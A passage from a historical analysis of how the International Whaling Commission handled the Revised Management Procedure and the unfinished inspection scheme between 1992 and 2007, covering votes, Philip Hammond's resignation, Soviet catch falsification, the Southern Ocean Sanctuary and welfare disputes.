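Each of the listed trials contains only one species, which is odd because the Committee itself had pointed to competition between whale species in the 1970s. The trials do cover part of the problem. If blue whales recover and eat the krill that minkes depend on, the sea can support fewer minkes, and the Committee had simulated a fall by half in the number of whales the sea can support. But the trials could not show whether hunting one species would help or harm another, or how it would affect the rest of the ecosystem. The Committee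 later advised that altering the algorithm further to allow for environmental change would gain little. Governments accepted the advice in 1994, though they thought that coming workshops on pollution and climate might still affect other parts of the scheme.

In the simulations that Aldrin and colleagues ran, the whalers also kill exactly as many whales as the limit allows. The false records in the table cover only the period before the procedure takes effect. The list includes no trial in which whalers secretly take twice their limit every year. This gives the demand for inspectors a scientific basis, since the evidence that the procedure is safe holds only if somebody makes sure that whalers keep to the limits.

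In a 1994 resolution, the Commission recorded that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. It asked its secretary to investigate the old records, and asked the scientists to test the effect of the false figures for each species and region before anyone set a catch limit there.

The Committee had always planned some further testing of that kind. The algorithm is a general method that assumes scientists know where one stock ends and another begins. According to Japan's RMP Team, the Committee runs separate simulations before it recommends the procedure for a species in a particular region. These focus on how stocks mix where whalers would hunt. Accepting the procedure therefore did not commit the Commission to any particular catch size.

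### What the 1992 draft still lacked

At their 1992 meeting, governments accepted the Committee's draft specification and declared the 1974 stock categories deficient. The new procedure has no such categories (International Whaling Commission, 1999), and in 1996 the Commission told its scientists to stop spending time on them. But the categories remained in the Schedule as its legal basis for classifying stocks.

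Some of the work left on the draft was scientific or editorial. The Committee still had to clarify the text, document the computer program, set minimum standards for the data, and write guidelines for surveys so that a whaling country could not simply supply a convenient number. It had done nearly all of this by 1994, and the Commission then accepted that the specification completed "the main scientific component" of a larger Revised Management Scheme (RMS).

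Governments had to supply the rest. In 1992 they had reaffirmed that the procedure would not take effect on its own, and in 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the finished procedure. In 1994 governments still had no agreed system of inspectors and observers, and no way to ensure that total catches of every kind stayed within the limits. They also had to write the whole scheme into the Schedule, which required three quarters of the votes.

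Gambell's editorial shows that some governments already wanted more than a method of calculation. He wrote that before they would contemplate any whaling, they would need to be satisfied "at the very least" that scientific assessments were accurate, monitoring was reliable and catch reports could be verified. He expected them to weigh the scientific evidence alongside concern about how humanely whalers killed and the increasingly common view that whales were worth at least as much alive as dead. As early as 1979, Britain had made better killing methods a condition for lifting the ban. The RMP does not deal with killing methods, and they were not among the outstanding steps the Commission listed in 1994.

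## 1992 to 1994: the Commission holds back and the committee chair resigns

Governments accepted a draft of the Revised Management Procedure at the 1992 annual meeting but did not adopt the finished text at the 1993 meeting. In 1994 they accepted it by resolution but kept it out of the Schedule, where it would have been binding. The table also includes a 1994 vote on a whale sanctuary, which became part of the same bargaining.

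| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 3 July 1992 | Accept the draft procedure | 16 | 1 | 11 |
| Kyoto, May 1993 | Resolution by Norway and Japan to proceed with the scheme | 6 | 18 | 13 |
| Puerto Vallarta, 26 May 1994 | Create the Southern Ocean Sanctuary | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| Puerto Vallarta, 27 May 1994 | Accept the finished procedure | consensus | | |

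### Glasgow, 1992

Australia, Finland, Germany, Switzerland and the United States put forward the Glasgow resolution as a compromise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). Norway voted against it because it wanted the moratorium to end immediately. Greg Donovan, the Commission's spokesman, told the newspaper that an inspection and observation scheme would follow within the year. Governments were therefore already asking for inspection while the scientists' procedure was still a draft.

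Donovan also said that whaling would not restart in 1992 and probably not in 1993, but that it might in 1994 if governments agreed at their next meeting. Iceland left the Commission that week, and Norway announced that it would resume commercial whaling in 1993 whatever the Commission decided.

On the last day of the meeting, John Gummer, the British agriculture minister, set out his government's terms in a parliamentary answer, printed in Hansard's *International Whaling Commission*. Britain would not consider a resumption of whaling unless stocks were healthy, governments had fully agreed on monitoring and inspection, and whalers had humane methods of killing. Gambell's editorial had listed much the same concerns earlier that year. The British statements of 1979 and 1981 that Morishita quotes did not mention inspection. Gummer also backed plans for a whale sanctuary around Antarctica, which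 would have closed the waters with the most minke whales even if all three conditions had been met.

### Kyoto, 1993

The United States had sponsored the Glasgow compromise, but its legislature opposed all commercial whaling. Both houses of the U.S. Congress agreed to *H.Con.Res.34* (1993) on 4 May, six days before the Kyoto meeting opened. The resolution declared that the country "should remain opposed to any resumption of commercial whaling". It cited widespread international support for the view that, for scientific, ecological and educational reasons, people should no longer hunt whales for profit. Congress also worried that governments would try to overturn the moratorium at Kyoto.

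The 1993 resolution expressed Congress's opinion and did not bind the president, but it specified no finding, method or system of inspection that would end the opposition to commercial whaling. Byrne, the American commissioner, had defended the 1982 vote by pointing to inadequate data and management, which better science and stricter rules could in principle fix. Also in 1982, Bonker had called an end to commercial whaling a long-sought American goal. Congress now stated that goal formally, just as the scientists were about to deliver what Byrne had said was missing.

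At Kyoto the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it. Robbins Barstow, director emeritus of the campaign group Cetacean Society International, wrote in April 1994 that the United States and 17 other countries had voted down a resolution from Norway and Japan on the wider management scheme. *Save the whales! Did Clinton sell out whales to sell missiles?* (1994), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, gives the full count as 18 against and 6 in favour, with 13 abstentions. Both sources describe the vote as a defeat for an attempt to restart whaling, so some of the 18 may have objected to new catches more than to the procedure. The three-quarters rule did not decide the outcome, because only a quarter of the votes cast were in favour.

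The Commission's 1994 resolution recounts the Glasgow acceptance and the Committee's later revisions, but it mentions the Kyoto meeting only for a resolution on environmental research, which governments passed unanimously. Governments there also set up a working group on whale-watching at Britain's suggestion, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. They promised to help four Japanese coastal communities that the ban had hurt, but did not allow them to catch any whales.

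Kazuo Shima, Japan's commissioner, said that his side believed in science and scientists, and that there was no place for "religious arguments", according to the press record that Caron collected for *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995). Campaigners and journalists, however, accused Japan of using aid to win the votes of small island states, which Shima denied. According to Animal People's *Whaling ban holds* (1993), the votes of four Caribbean countries were enough to delay a French proposal for the Antarctic sanctuary.

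### Hammond's letter and the replies

Philip Hammond, a British specialist in whale, dolphin and seal populations, resigned as chair of the Scientific Committee within four weeks of the meeting. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* quoted from his letter to Gambell and drew on an interview with him.

Hammond pointed out that the Commission had waited many years for the procedure, and that a committee of about a hundred scientists had argued intensely over it before backing it unanimously. Governments had nevertheless left its future "in the air". He argued that even a government worried about careless whaling risked little by voting yes, because adopting the procedure would not have committed it to ending the moratorium. Governments would still have had to debate whether whalers could kill humanely, and what kind of international observers could stop a fleet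 from exceeding its quota. He concluded that the reasons for refusing "were nothing to do with science, they were political".

He asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice on a matter of primary importance "with contempt". The role had taken more than a third of his working time that year, and he could no longer justify this to himself or his employer. He stayed on the Committee as an ordinary member. Soon afterwards he told a Japanese news agency that it was unacceptable for a body with a mandate to manage whaling to lack "a workable procedure on its books".

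The weakest step in this argument is the claim that adoption carried little risk. This was true for governments that would accept whaling under strict rules. A government that wanted to end whaling for good risked more, because after adoption it could no longer have cited scientific uncertainty and would have had to defend the ban on grounds of inspection or cruelty alone. Donovan's timetable from the previous year gave such a government reason for alarm. Refusing to adopt would then have been rational, but still political in Hammond's sense.

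Scientific concerns may still have mattered to some delegations. Craig Van Nolte, who briefed American animal-protection lobbyists, told Animal People that the independent reviewers hired by the United States had found the procedure too simple, short of sound data and in need of far more testing. Their report was announced in January 1994, so it cannot have justified a vote in May 1993, but similar doubts may already have influenced the American delegation. The later history of the text favours Hammond, because the specification that governments accepted in 1994 was the one in the Committee's 1993 report, with some amendments. Most of the accompanying guidelines on surveys and data were also in that report.

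Peter Taylor, of a group of independent scientists called Terramares, replied within days in *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to the same newspaper. He asked whether adopting the procedure would not have been "just as much a political act as its non-adoption". In one sense he was right, since only governments, which are political bodies, could adopt it. But Hammond was complaining about their reasons. Political bodies can act on scientific advice, and he thought the Commission had ignored it.

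Taylor's other points are stronger. He wrote that nobody outside the Committee had yet established that the procedure was safe, and that outside scientists found it almost impossible to follow. That was a fair objection in June 1993, before the American review appeared. He also pointed out that the science could not handle several species at once, and the Committee's simulations had the same gap. Whether he was right to fear that whaling might reduce minkes to "unacceptable levels" depends on what level is acceptable. In the Committee's model, hunted stocks settled at around three quarters of their original size, which some people would call healthy and others would call an unnecessary loss.

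He also called Hammond's team "victims of a political Convention" and said their remit was too narrow. They might have found the right answer, he wrote, but "the question was wrong in the first place". He was objecting to the treaty's assumption that whaling should continue if it can be made sustainable. More testing could have met his doubts about safety, but not this objection.

Norway's whalers, exempt from the moratorium because their government had objected to it, killed their first commercial whale of the year on 17 June 1993. That month, the Swedish foreign minister, Margaretha af Ugglas, said Sweden could accept limited whaling that did not wipe out the whales. This was consistent with what Sweden had told the Commission in 1979, so at least one government that voted for the ban had not moved on to other reasons for supporting it.

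### What campaigners argued in 1994

Barstow's April 1994 article gave three practical reasons to reject a catch-limit procedure for the foreseeable future, "no matter how carefully devised": whalers' past catch figures were unreliable, nobody could enforce limits, and nobody could predict how environmental change would affect whales.

His evidence on catch figures was new and serious. Ernst Cherny, who had worked on Soviet whaling expeditions as a young man, had just published figures kept by scientists on board, and the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) circulated them in February. In the 1961/62 season one Soviet fleet killed 1,568 humpback whales, while the Soviet Union reported 270 for all four of its fleets. Two seasons later the same fleet killed 530 blue whales, while the reported total for all four was 74. Another fleet killed 1,200 right whales, none of which appeared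 in the official report.

Such lies matter because the procedure reconstructs a stock's history from past catches. If whalers understate their catches, the original stock looks smaller than it was, and the remaining stock looks closer to full recovery. The procedure may then allow hunting too soon. The Committee had tested it against records that were half the true figure, but these Soviet figures were off by a factor of six or seven. Other countries' records would have diluted the error, though, and the procedure would not have allowed hunting of the species in Cherny's examples for a long time. Barstow thought the discovery cast suspicion on every other record too.

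This argument does not count as rationale drift, because it rests on new evidence about the harm that worried governments in 1982, the loss of whale stocks through bad data. It also called for work that scientists could do, and the Commission assigned it to them in 1994.

Barstow based his argument about enforcement on the same scandal. He thought catch reports could be reliable only with foreign observers on every whaling ship, and that the cost would be close to prohibitive. He also argued that a total ban is easier to police because any whale meat on sale is then illegal, while even a small legal quota gives poachers cover. The best evidence for this was a DNA test of meat sold as minke in Japanese shops. The molecular biologists Scott Baker and Steve Palumbi identified 16 samples, of which only eight were pure minke. Four were fin whale, two were dolphin, and two were mixed or uncertain.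 The sample was small, and the meat was sold during the moratorium, when Japan's research hunt was supplying legal minke meat. The ban had therefore not removed the cover that Barstow feared.

He argued that the unknown combined effect of environmental changes ruled out any catch above zero, citing a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, that listed pollution, warming, toxic algae and ozone loss. The Scientific Committee disagreed because it thought the procedure dealt adequately with such concerns. It added that the species most at risk might well be those already so depleted that the procedure would set their catch limits at zero anyway.

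Barstow's case rested mainly on a "matter of principle", rather than on these problems, and he saw no room for compromise on it. He argued that if most governments thought nobody should kill whales for profit, it would be hypocritical of them to adopt a method for doing so. Kathryn Fuller, president of the World Wildlife Fund in the United States, argued similarly in a letter to Vice President Al Gore on 12 May 1994. She doubted that commercial whaling could be sustainable, but wrote that even if it could, "it cannot be justified". She explained that the whalers came from rich countries, served a luxury market, met nobody's basic needs and did nothing for conservation.

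Other campaigners were more willing to accept the procedure. According to an internal Greenpeace memo of 29 March, which dissenting staff leaked, the organisation "does not oppose whaling, in principle" and would not obstruct the procedure's provisional adoption. A Greenpeace official then told staff that the phrase referred to subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, although the memo did not mention such hunting. IFAW, whose scientific adviser Sidney Holt had helped draft the procedure, defended it as more cautious than the New Management Procedure.

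A dispute over Norway's minkes supported IFAW's view. Justin Cooke, whose algorithm the Committee had chosen, argued that the Norwegian estimate of 86,700 whales contained a mathematical error and that the true figure was 53,000. The procedure would have limited Norway to one commercially hunted whale a year at the lower figure, according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994). That June Norway authorised a catch of about 300, including whales taken for research. So campaigners who rejected the procedure also rejected a limit that might have been far tighter than Norway's own.

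### The Southern Ocean Sanctuary

Greenpeace, IFAW and, at first, the World Wildlife Fund were willing to let the procedure pass because they wanted the Antarctic sanctuary more. The American government had a similar trade in mind, but for a while its priority was the procedure. An unnamed American source told a British newspaper that after protests in Washington the delegation suddenly had orders to "move heaven and earth" for the sanctuary.

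The Commission created the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary on 26 May 1994 in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico. The International Whaling Commission's *Final Press Release* (1994) records 23 votes in favour and one against, with six abstentions, after a Japanese and Norwegian amendment had failed by 23 to 6. Japan cast the one vote against. The sanctuary extends north from Antarctica to the 40th parallel, except around the tip of South America, and governments agreed to review it after ten years.

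The Southern Ocean sanctuary clause, paragraph 7(b) of the Schedule, bans commercial whaling in the area "irrespective of the conservation status of baleen and toothed whale stocks", whereas the moratorium promised a review of the catch limits. A perfect survey showing plentiful minkes would not lift the sanctuary's ban. Even if the Commission removed the moratorium, whalers could not hunt Antarctic minkes commercially unless three quarters of the votes also went against the sanctuary.

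Morishita argues that the Commission would not have needed this second ban if the first had been a permanent prohibition. That is a reasonable point about the text of paragraph 10(e), but the second ban would make equal sense if its supporters had always wanted a permanent ban and now feared losing the first.

He also argues that the sanctuary breached the treaty because it had no scientific justification. Ten years later, outside experts commissioned by the Scientific Committee wrote that the sanctuary was "not ecologically justified" and that its goals were too vague to measure. They recommended clearer goals and a proper management plan, but did not call for abolishing the sanctuary. A defender could reply that the treaty explicitly lets the Commission close waters to whalers, and that closing an area regardless of stock estimates protects whales if those estimates are wrong.

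The sanctuary was a more straightforward way to act on a broader objection to whaling than keeping the moratorium on new grounds. Governments that wanted no whaling in the Antarctic, however many whales there were, wrote that into a new rule and won the required majority for it, without having to stretch the moratorium's stated condition.

### Acceptance without effect

The next day governments accepted the Revised Management Procedure by consensus, though Mexico, Ireland and India voiced reservations. The sponsors were the same five countries that had proposed the Glasgow compromise. One of them, the United States, had led the opposition in 1993 and now returned to its 1992 position. Animal People, which was hostile to the procedure, attributed the change to a $625 million missile sale to Norway. That claim is weakly supported, because its main source was an unnamed member of the American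 delegation.

In the autumn of 1993 Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, told Gore that her government would not help design a management scheme if somebody could then use "legal loopholes to block acceptance and retain the moratorium". Gore promised not to "pull a 'fast one' at the end". He said he wanted a scheme that would allow whaling to resume while removing suspicion that whalers would break the rules. At about the same time, the White House told Congress that the United States was "deeply opposed to commercial whaling". The two statements are compatible only if the administration was ready to permit whaling under strict enough rules despite opposing it, and Congress had ruled that out in May.

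According to the resolution's preamble, the 1974 rules had proved deficient, and the Commission adopted the moratorium in paragraph 10(e) "as a consequence of these deficiencies". In the same resolution, the Commission accepted the procedure that was to replace those rules. A reader relying on the preamble alone could conclude that the reason for the ban had gone. But the preamble omits the differing attitudes to whaling that the Commission mentions elsewhere as a factor in 1982.

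The operative clauses do not support that conclusion. The International Whaling Commission reaffirmed that nobody should implement the procedure until every part of the Revised Management Scheme was in the Schedule, and confirmed that nothing in the resolution authorised any activity contrary to the moratorium or to a sanctuary. Reflecting the Soviet revelations, it asked for an inspection system that would fully deal with under-reported and misreported catches. It also agreed that, under the finished scheme, whalers could hunt only populations for which the Scientific Committee had calculated a catch limit and the Commission had approved it. All other limits would stay at zero.

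According to the press release, this work had to come before the Commission "would consider establishing catch limits other than zero". Paragraph 10(e) had required the Commission to consider such limits by 1990. A defender of the ban could say that governments had considered them and found the safeguards missing. To a whaling country, the Commission's duty to consider other limits now depended on an agreement that opponents of whaling could withhold.

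People disagreed widely about how long that agreement would take. Helen McLachlan of Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals expected legal whaling within two years. Gene Buck, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, thought it could resume by 1996 and would by 2006. Greenpeace, explaining why it could let the procedure pass, said the delay might last as long as 50 years.

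## 1994 to 2007: the inspection scheme that was never agreed

In 1994 the International Whaling Commission set up a working group to finish the Revised Management Scheme, the rules that would accompany the catch-limit procedure. According to the Commission, the group was to design an effective system of inspection and observation, make sure that total catches stayed within the limits, and write the whole scheme into the Schedule. By June 2005 it was working through a list of fifteen items, and governments still disagreed about policy on every one. A year later it reported an impasse.

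### Why a catch limit needs enforcing

The Revised Management Procedure calculates catch limits from surveys and catch records, and the whalers supply the records. The invented Stock B has 16,000 whales, natural growth of 163 a year and a catch limit of 250. If whalers take 250, the stock shrinks by about 90 that year. If they take 500 and report 250, it shrinks by about 340, and the next calculation uses a false catch figure. Later surveys would show the stock falling, but the procedure gives each survey little weight, so the limit would come down slowly.

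Inspectors who work for the whalers' own government are only a partial safeguard, since the Soviet government falsified its fleets' catch figures. Many delegations therefore wanted observers from other countries on board as well. An observer sees only one ship, but tracking devices that report other boats' positions can show whether those boats hunted out of season or in closed waters.

A DNA register is a check on whale meat sold on land. The authorities keep a genetic profile of every whale that licensed crews kill, then buy meat in shops and compare it with the profiles. Meat that matches no profile came from somewhere else, perhaps from a poacher or a fishing net. Governments wanted this check because tests had found fin whale and dolphin on sale as minke in Japan.

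### How the scheme grew

The table shows when each item first appears in the Commission's accounts as part of the scheme or part of a bargain over it. Individual delegations may have raised some of them earlier.

| Item | Purpose | First appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and observers | Check the catch at sea | 1994 |
| Counting catches of every kind | Keep the total within the limit | 1994 |
| Limits on scientific whaling | Stop hunting outside the scheme | 1997, in the Irish compromise |
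| Vessel tracking | Show where boats have hunted | 2001 |
| DNA registers and market sampling | Detect illegal meat | 2001 |
| Cost sharing | Decide who pays | 2001 |
| Compliance review | Judge breaches and advise on a response | 2001–02 |
| Animal welfare data | Record how whales die | 2002 |
| Restrictions on hunting areas | Keep whalers near their own coasts | 1997, and again in 2002 |
| Sanctuaries | Protect closed waters and whale-watching | 1997, and again in 2004 |

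Governments settled one of the original tasks fairly quickly. By 1999 they had confirmed how the procedure should count whales drowned in fishing nets, taken by indigenous hunters, or killed under research permits (International Whaling Commission 2000). Most of the items added in 2001 and 2002 also help to enforce a catch limit, so their late arrival proves little about anybody's motives. Animal welfare data does not help to enforce a limit, and restrictions on scientific whaling help only partly. Research kills would count against the total for a stock that had a catch limit, but Article VIII also lets governments issue permits for stocks that have none.

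### The Irish compromise of 1997

The inspection scheme made little progress at first. After the 1995 meeting, Michael Jack, a British agriculture minister, told Parliament that positions on it "remain far apart" (Hansard, 1995).

Two years later Michael Canny of Ireland, the Commission's deputy chair, tried to settle the larger dispute with a single compromise. Whalers from communities with a long whaling tradition could hunt within 200 miles of the coast, under close monitoring, and the rest of the world's oceans would become a whale sanctuary. Whalers would have to sell the meat locally, and Japan would phase out its research hunts. Canny called it "share the pain, share the gain" in the Los Angeles Times' *Global Conference on Whales Debates 'To Hunt or Not to Hunt?'*.

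Canny said his plan would reduce the number of whales killed. This was plausible, because whaling continued despite the moratorium. In the 1998 season Norway took 625 minkes under its objection, and in 1998/99 Japan took 389 in the Antarctic under a research permit. The Irish plan would have ended the Antarctic hunt, but its effect on the total catch would have depended on coastal quotas, which nobody had set. Campaigners feared that other countries would also start coastal whaling and smuggle the meat to Japan.

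Will Martin, the head of the American delegation, told the meeting that his government was "opposed to commercial whaling in any form". He objected that the plan would legitimise what Norway and Japan were doing. The United States and most of the others who spoke agreed to keep discussing the plan, but better inspection could not have met an objection to commercial whaling itself. Canny held informal talks for at least two more years without reaching agreement.

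### The chair's package of 2004

In July 2000 the Commission resolved to speed up work on the scheme. It then set up a series of drafting and specialist groups, and in 2003 the new chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, gathered a small group of governments to look for a way forward. Iceland and Japan sat with Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Fischer wrote a set of proposals from their discussions and presented it at the 2004 annual meeting in Sorrento. Its main terms were:

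- the Revised Management Procedure as the scientists had specified it;
- whaling only in national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years;
- inspectors and international observers on all boats where practical, with tracking devices instead on very small boats that went out for less than a day;
- national DNA registers and market sampling, with outside review;
- a committee to report on breaches and advise the Commission on how serious they were;
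- shared payment for some international costs, with governments paying for their own national measures;
- a voluntary code of conduct for scientific whaling;
- a rule that whalers should cause no "unnecessary suffering", with voluntary reporting of data on how whales died.

Fischer also proposed amending paragraph 10(e) to give the moratorium an end date, which it lacked. The paragraph would have become invalid on a specific day, provided that all whaling then took place under the full scheme. Whalers could then have hunted only in areas and for species on which the Scientific Committee had given advice under the procedure, and Fischer noted that there were very few of these.

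Some governments thought the package a good basis for further work. Others objected to ending the moratorium as part of it, to how it shared costs and to its omission of sanctuaries. They also thought its measures on catch verification, welfare, compliance and scientific whaling were too weak. In a statement published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, Japan told the meeting that it had already made "substantial compromises". It added that its public and parliament wanted it to consider all options for resuming whaling if the Commission had no reasonable scheme in place by the next annual meeting.

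Governments then agreed by consensus to try to finish the text in time for that meeting. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on completion of the Revised Management Scheme (RMS)* (2004) says Fischer's proposal made considerable progress in identifying what a broad agreement would need.

### Ulsan and the impasse

The working group met in Borgholm, Sweden, that winter and in Copenhagen the following spring. At Borgholm, every element of Fischer's package met opposition from at least some governments. Delegates decided to write out further options instead of looking for compromises. The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) lists five options for inspection, four for costs, four for scientific whaling and five for the future of paragraph 10(e). When Fischer asked the group in June 2005 whether it had a text to put forward,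 nobody answered.

Japan then proposed its own scheme, which would have lifted the moratorium, at the annual meeting in Ulsan, South Korea. According to OrcaLab's *IWC day two* (2005), written by a campaigner who attended, the American delegation objected that it would also have abolished every sanctuary and left scientific whaling unlimited. The proposal lost by 23 votes to 29, with five abstentions. It needed three quarters of the votes and won 44 per cent, less than a simple majority.

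At the same meeting, Japan damaged its own case on scientific whaling by presenting plans for a new Antarctic research hunt of about 850 minkes a year, roughly double the earlier number, along with fin whales and later humpbacks. The meeting voted 30 to 27 to urge Japan to withdraw the plan or use non-lethal methods. Several delegations had called scientific whaling the most important issue in the talks, and the plan gave them a concrete example of what a voluntary code might allow.

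The International Whaling Commission voted on two draft resolutions on how to continue. The one from Denmark and South Korea lost by 2 votes to 26, with 27 abstentions. The two votes in favour were presumably those of its sponsors. According to a campaigner's account in OrcaLab's *IWC day five* (2005), the Danish commissioner, who had insisted on the vote, compared himself to Pontius Pilate. A rival text from Germany, Ireland and South Africa, which called for another meeting, passed by 25 to 3, with 28 abstentions. Many governments abstained on both because they thought neither went far enough, according to the Commission's *Chair's Summary Report for the 57th Annual Meeting* (2005).

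Delegates held the extra meeting in Cambridge in early 2006 and agreed to postpone further collective work. At the annual meeting that June, the group could not recommend anything further, and the Commission planned no formal work on the scheme for the coming year.

### Did each concession meet a new demand?

Morishita blames the failure to agree on a scheme on the governments that opposed whaling. He counts more than 40 meetings in over ten years, and says that whenever the whaling side accepted one condition, its opponents proposed another. He infers that the opponents never meant to finish the scheme. He also reports their reply that the whaling side had refused to take international observers or to pay for enforcement. Both claims can be checked against the records on observers and animal welfare.

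The Commission's spokesman had promised an inspection and observation scheme in 1992, and Britain insisted on an enforceable one in 1995. Japan did not reject the idea, and in 1999 delegates worked from a text it had drafted, according to the International Whaling Commission (2000). By February 2001 the open question was how much observer coverage to require. In 2003 Japan told the Commission that a quota it had requested, 150 minke and 150 Bryde's whales, would have come with international observers, according to Scoop. In 2005 the working group's list of options still included an observer on every vessel, whatever its size. The whaling countries had moved some way on observers, while their opponents were still asking for the same thing as before, in some cases in its strictest form.

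Inspecting small boats was difficult in practice. Norway put a national inspector on every whaling vessel from 1993 to 2004, which cost about 6 million kroner, or $950,000, a year. The government paid because the whalers' income could not cover it. On the smallest boats, one of the crew had to stay ashore and lose his earnings to make room. Inspectors were available for less than two months, so crews who lost time to bad weather tended to go for the largest whales.

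Norway responded with the "blue box", a sealed computer that logged a boat's position and used sensors to record when the crew fired the harpoon gun and hauled a whale on board. In a 2004 trial on 13 boats it registered 235 whales, and the numbers, times and positions agreed with the logbooks. Some sensors failed on individual whales, especially on wooden boats, but the remaining data were enough to confirm each catch. Each box cost less than £8,500, so equipping the 29 boats in the next trial would have cost under £250,000. Norway's own veterinary scientist developed and reported on the system, and no outsider had yet tested it. Even so, it was a serious attempt to do what inspection was originally meant to do, which was to make sure that whalers did not exceed their limit.

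Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and Spain were not satisfied, and most of their objections concerned suffering. The box could not show how many rifle shots a crew had fired at a wounded whale, where the shots had struck, or how long the whale took to die. Australia doubted that whalers would kill as quickly without an inspector watching. New Zealand also objected that the box could not identify the species, which matters for catch limits, and Norway replied that it took a DNA sample from every whale. So by 2005 some governments still wanted people on board, but now partly to watch for cruelty.

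### Animal welfare enters the scheme

Britain had asked for better killing methods since 1979, and John Gummer had repeated the condition in 1992. But for years the Commission handled this demand separately from the inspection scheme, which did not cover killing methods as governments defined it in 1994. The Commission adopted an action plan on humane killing in 1992 and revised it in 1995 after a workshop. At the 1995 meeting, Britain and New Zealand first wanted to ban the electric lance, which whalers used to kill wounded animals. They settled for a resolution urging governments to suspend its use, because a ban would have needed three quarters of the votes.

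Welfare data had joined the agenda for the scheme by October 2002. Fischer's package then included a general rule against unnecessary suffering, and several governments called it inadequate. In 2005 Britain tabled minimum conditions to go into the Schedule. Its draft covered everything from the harpoon to the weather:

- a whaling method must reliably cause immediate death or insensibility;
- gunners must pass a test every year;
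- crews must break off a chase after a maximum time;
- nobody may hunt in a swell of a metre or more;
- gunners may aim at a minke only in the head or upper chest.

Britain left the maximum chase time blank and acknowledged that accurate specifications would need further research. Governments could therefore have adopted the principle in 2005, but whalers could not have known how to comply. The standard was also higher than the best-documented hunt had reached. Norway said that about 80 per cent of its whales died instantly after more than 25 years of improvements to the hunt, and called this exceptional for the hunting of wild animals. New Zealand cited a whale that had taken 15 minutes and seven rifle shots to kill.

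Morishita could also have pointed to a flaw in the British position. After the talks, the UK Government stated that "there is no humane way to kill a whale at sea", and then recommended its killing conditions for any future agreement. The two statements are consistent if the conditions were meant to reduce suffering in a hunt that Britain opposed anyway. But they conflict with treating humane killing as a condition that whalers could meet to end the ban, as Britain had seemed to do in 1981.

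Norway accused Australia of using welfare to sabotage an agreement, which Australia denied. Either way, this was not a case of the whaling countries accepting one condition and then facing another. On the opening day at Ulsan, Japan tried to remove whale killing methods and several other subjects from the agenda, but failed when governments voted 29 to 28 to close the debate. Morishita's description fits welfare better than observers, because governments did add welfare to the scheme late. But welfare was an old British condition, and Japan was still resisting it when the talks collapsed.

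### Costs, penalties and good faith

Whaling countries' own statements give some support to the charge that they resisted the cost of enforcement. In *Opening Statement Of Japans Minoru Morimoto To IWC*, from 2001, Japan's commissioner asked for a scheme "realistic to implement and be paid for by all members". Other governments wanted the whaling countries to pay for everything. Both positions are defensible. Whalers would profit from the hunt, so they could be expected to pay for policing it, but their opponents wanted the most expensive kind of policing. Fischer's proposal split the cost, but governments did not agree on how to divide it.

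At Ulsan, New Zealand's Chris Carter named Japan's refusal to change its position on observer coverage and the verification of kills as the main obstacle. But some proposals from Japan's opponents would have been hard for any whaling country to accept. Britain wanted catch limits to last no more than three years and then return to zero unless the Commission renewed them. Since every catch limit belongs in the Schedule, a renewal would need three quarters of the votes, so opponents of whaling could have ended any hunt within three years by withholding theirs. Britain argued that governments should be able to consider a country's compliance record before allowing more whaling, and pointed out that other fisheries bodies cut quotas for breaches.

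Asking for strict rules did not in itself show bad faith. Sweden had told the Commission in 1979 that it was prepared to discuss reopening whaling, and its foreign minister had accepted limited hunting in principle in 1993. It hosted one of the working group's meetings and offered to draft a compromise after Japan's defeat. Yet it also broadly supported Britain's ideas on compliance and helped Britain and New Zealand write a system that would label whale meat and might have traced it to the shop. Japan, Norway and Iceland resisted that system, partly because Japan held that the Commission had no authority over trade.

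### Whether agreement would end the moratorium

A complete scheme would not have lifted the ban by itself, since paragraph 10(e) would have stayed in the Schedule until the Commission removed it. Norway wanted the paragraph removed as soon as governments agreed on the scheme, while others wanted to keep the two decisions separate.

The objection procedure made each side wary of going first. If governments repealed paragraph 10(e) and adopted the scheme on the same day, a whaling country could object to the scheme alone and be free of both the ban and the new rules. If governments adopted the scheme first, opponents of whaling could get the strict rules they wanted and still keep the zero limit. The working group considered repealing paragraph 10(e) soon after adopting the scheme, or keeping the paragraph and gradually granting exemptions from it. It also considered wording that would allow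 whaling only under the scheme, but Japan complained that one such option seemed to limit its right to object.

The drafting problem came from a disagreement about what the scheme was for. Whaling countries saw it as the last condition for ending the moratorium. Several opponents thought whaling could not resume without it, but did not promise to allow whaling once it existed. The 1994 resolution supported their reading, since it made the scheme a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. These opponents told the working group that they were entitled to help write the scheme, so that whaling would meet the highest standards if it ever resumed. The whaling countries replied that a government opposed to all commercial whaling was working against the aims of the treaty.

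Rebecca Hayden of Greenpeace responded to Fischer's package by calling the idea that the moratorium "could be automatically lifted" absurd, in a statement published by Scoop (2004). She also said that the United States had already rejected the link. A campaign group is not the best source for an American position, but her account matches what Martin had told the 1997 meeting. Without a link between the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium, the talks offered whaling countries very little, because they would have been accepting costs and observers for a hunt that their opponents could still forbid.

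This makes the impasse weak evidence for either account of the moratorium. Defenders of the ban are right that the inspection scheme did not exist. But some of the governments whose agreement it required did not intend to end the ban in return, so the scheme's absence does not show that finishing it would have ended the ban.

### The resolutions of 2006 and 2007

By 2006 the whaling side had enough members to win a majority. On 18 June, at the annual meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, governments adopted the International Whaling Commission's *St. Kitts and Nevis Declaration* (2006) by 33 votes to 32 with one abstention, according to the policy institute IISD (2006). Thirty governments had sponsored it, among them Japan, Norway, Iceland, Russia and many small island and African states.

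They declared that the moratorium was "clearly intended as a temporary measure" and "no longer necessary". They noted that the Commission had adopted it without advice from the Scientific Committee, and that research had since shown many stocks to be abundant. They also held that it was contrary to the treaty to oppose sustainable commercial whaling regardless of the state of the stocks.

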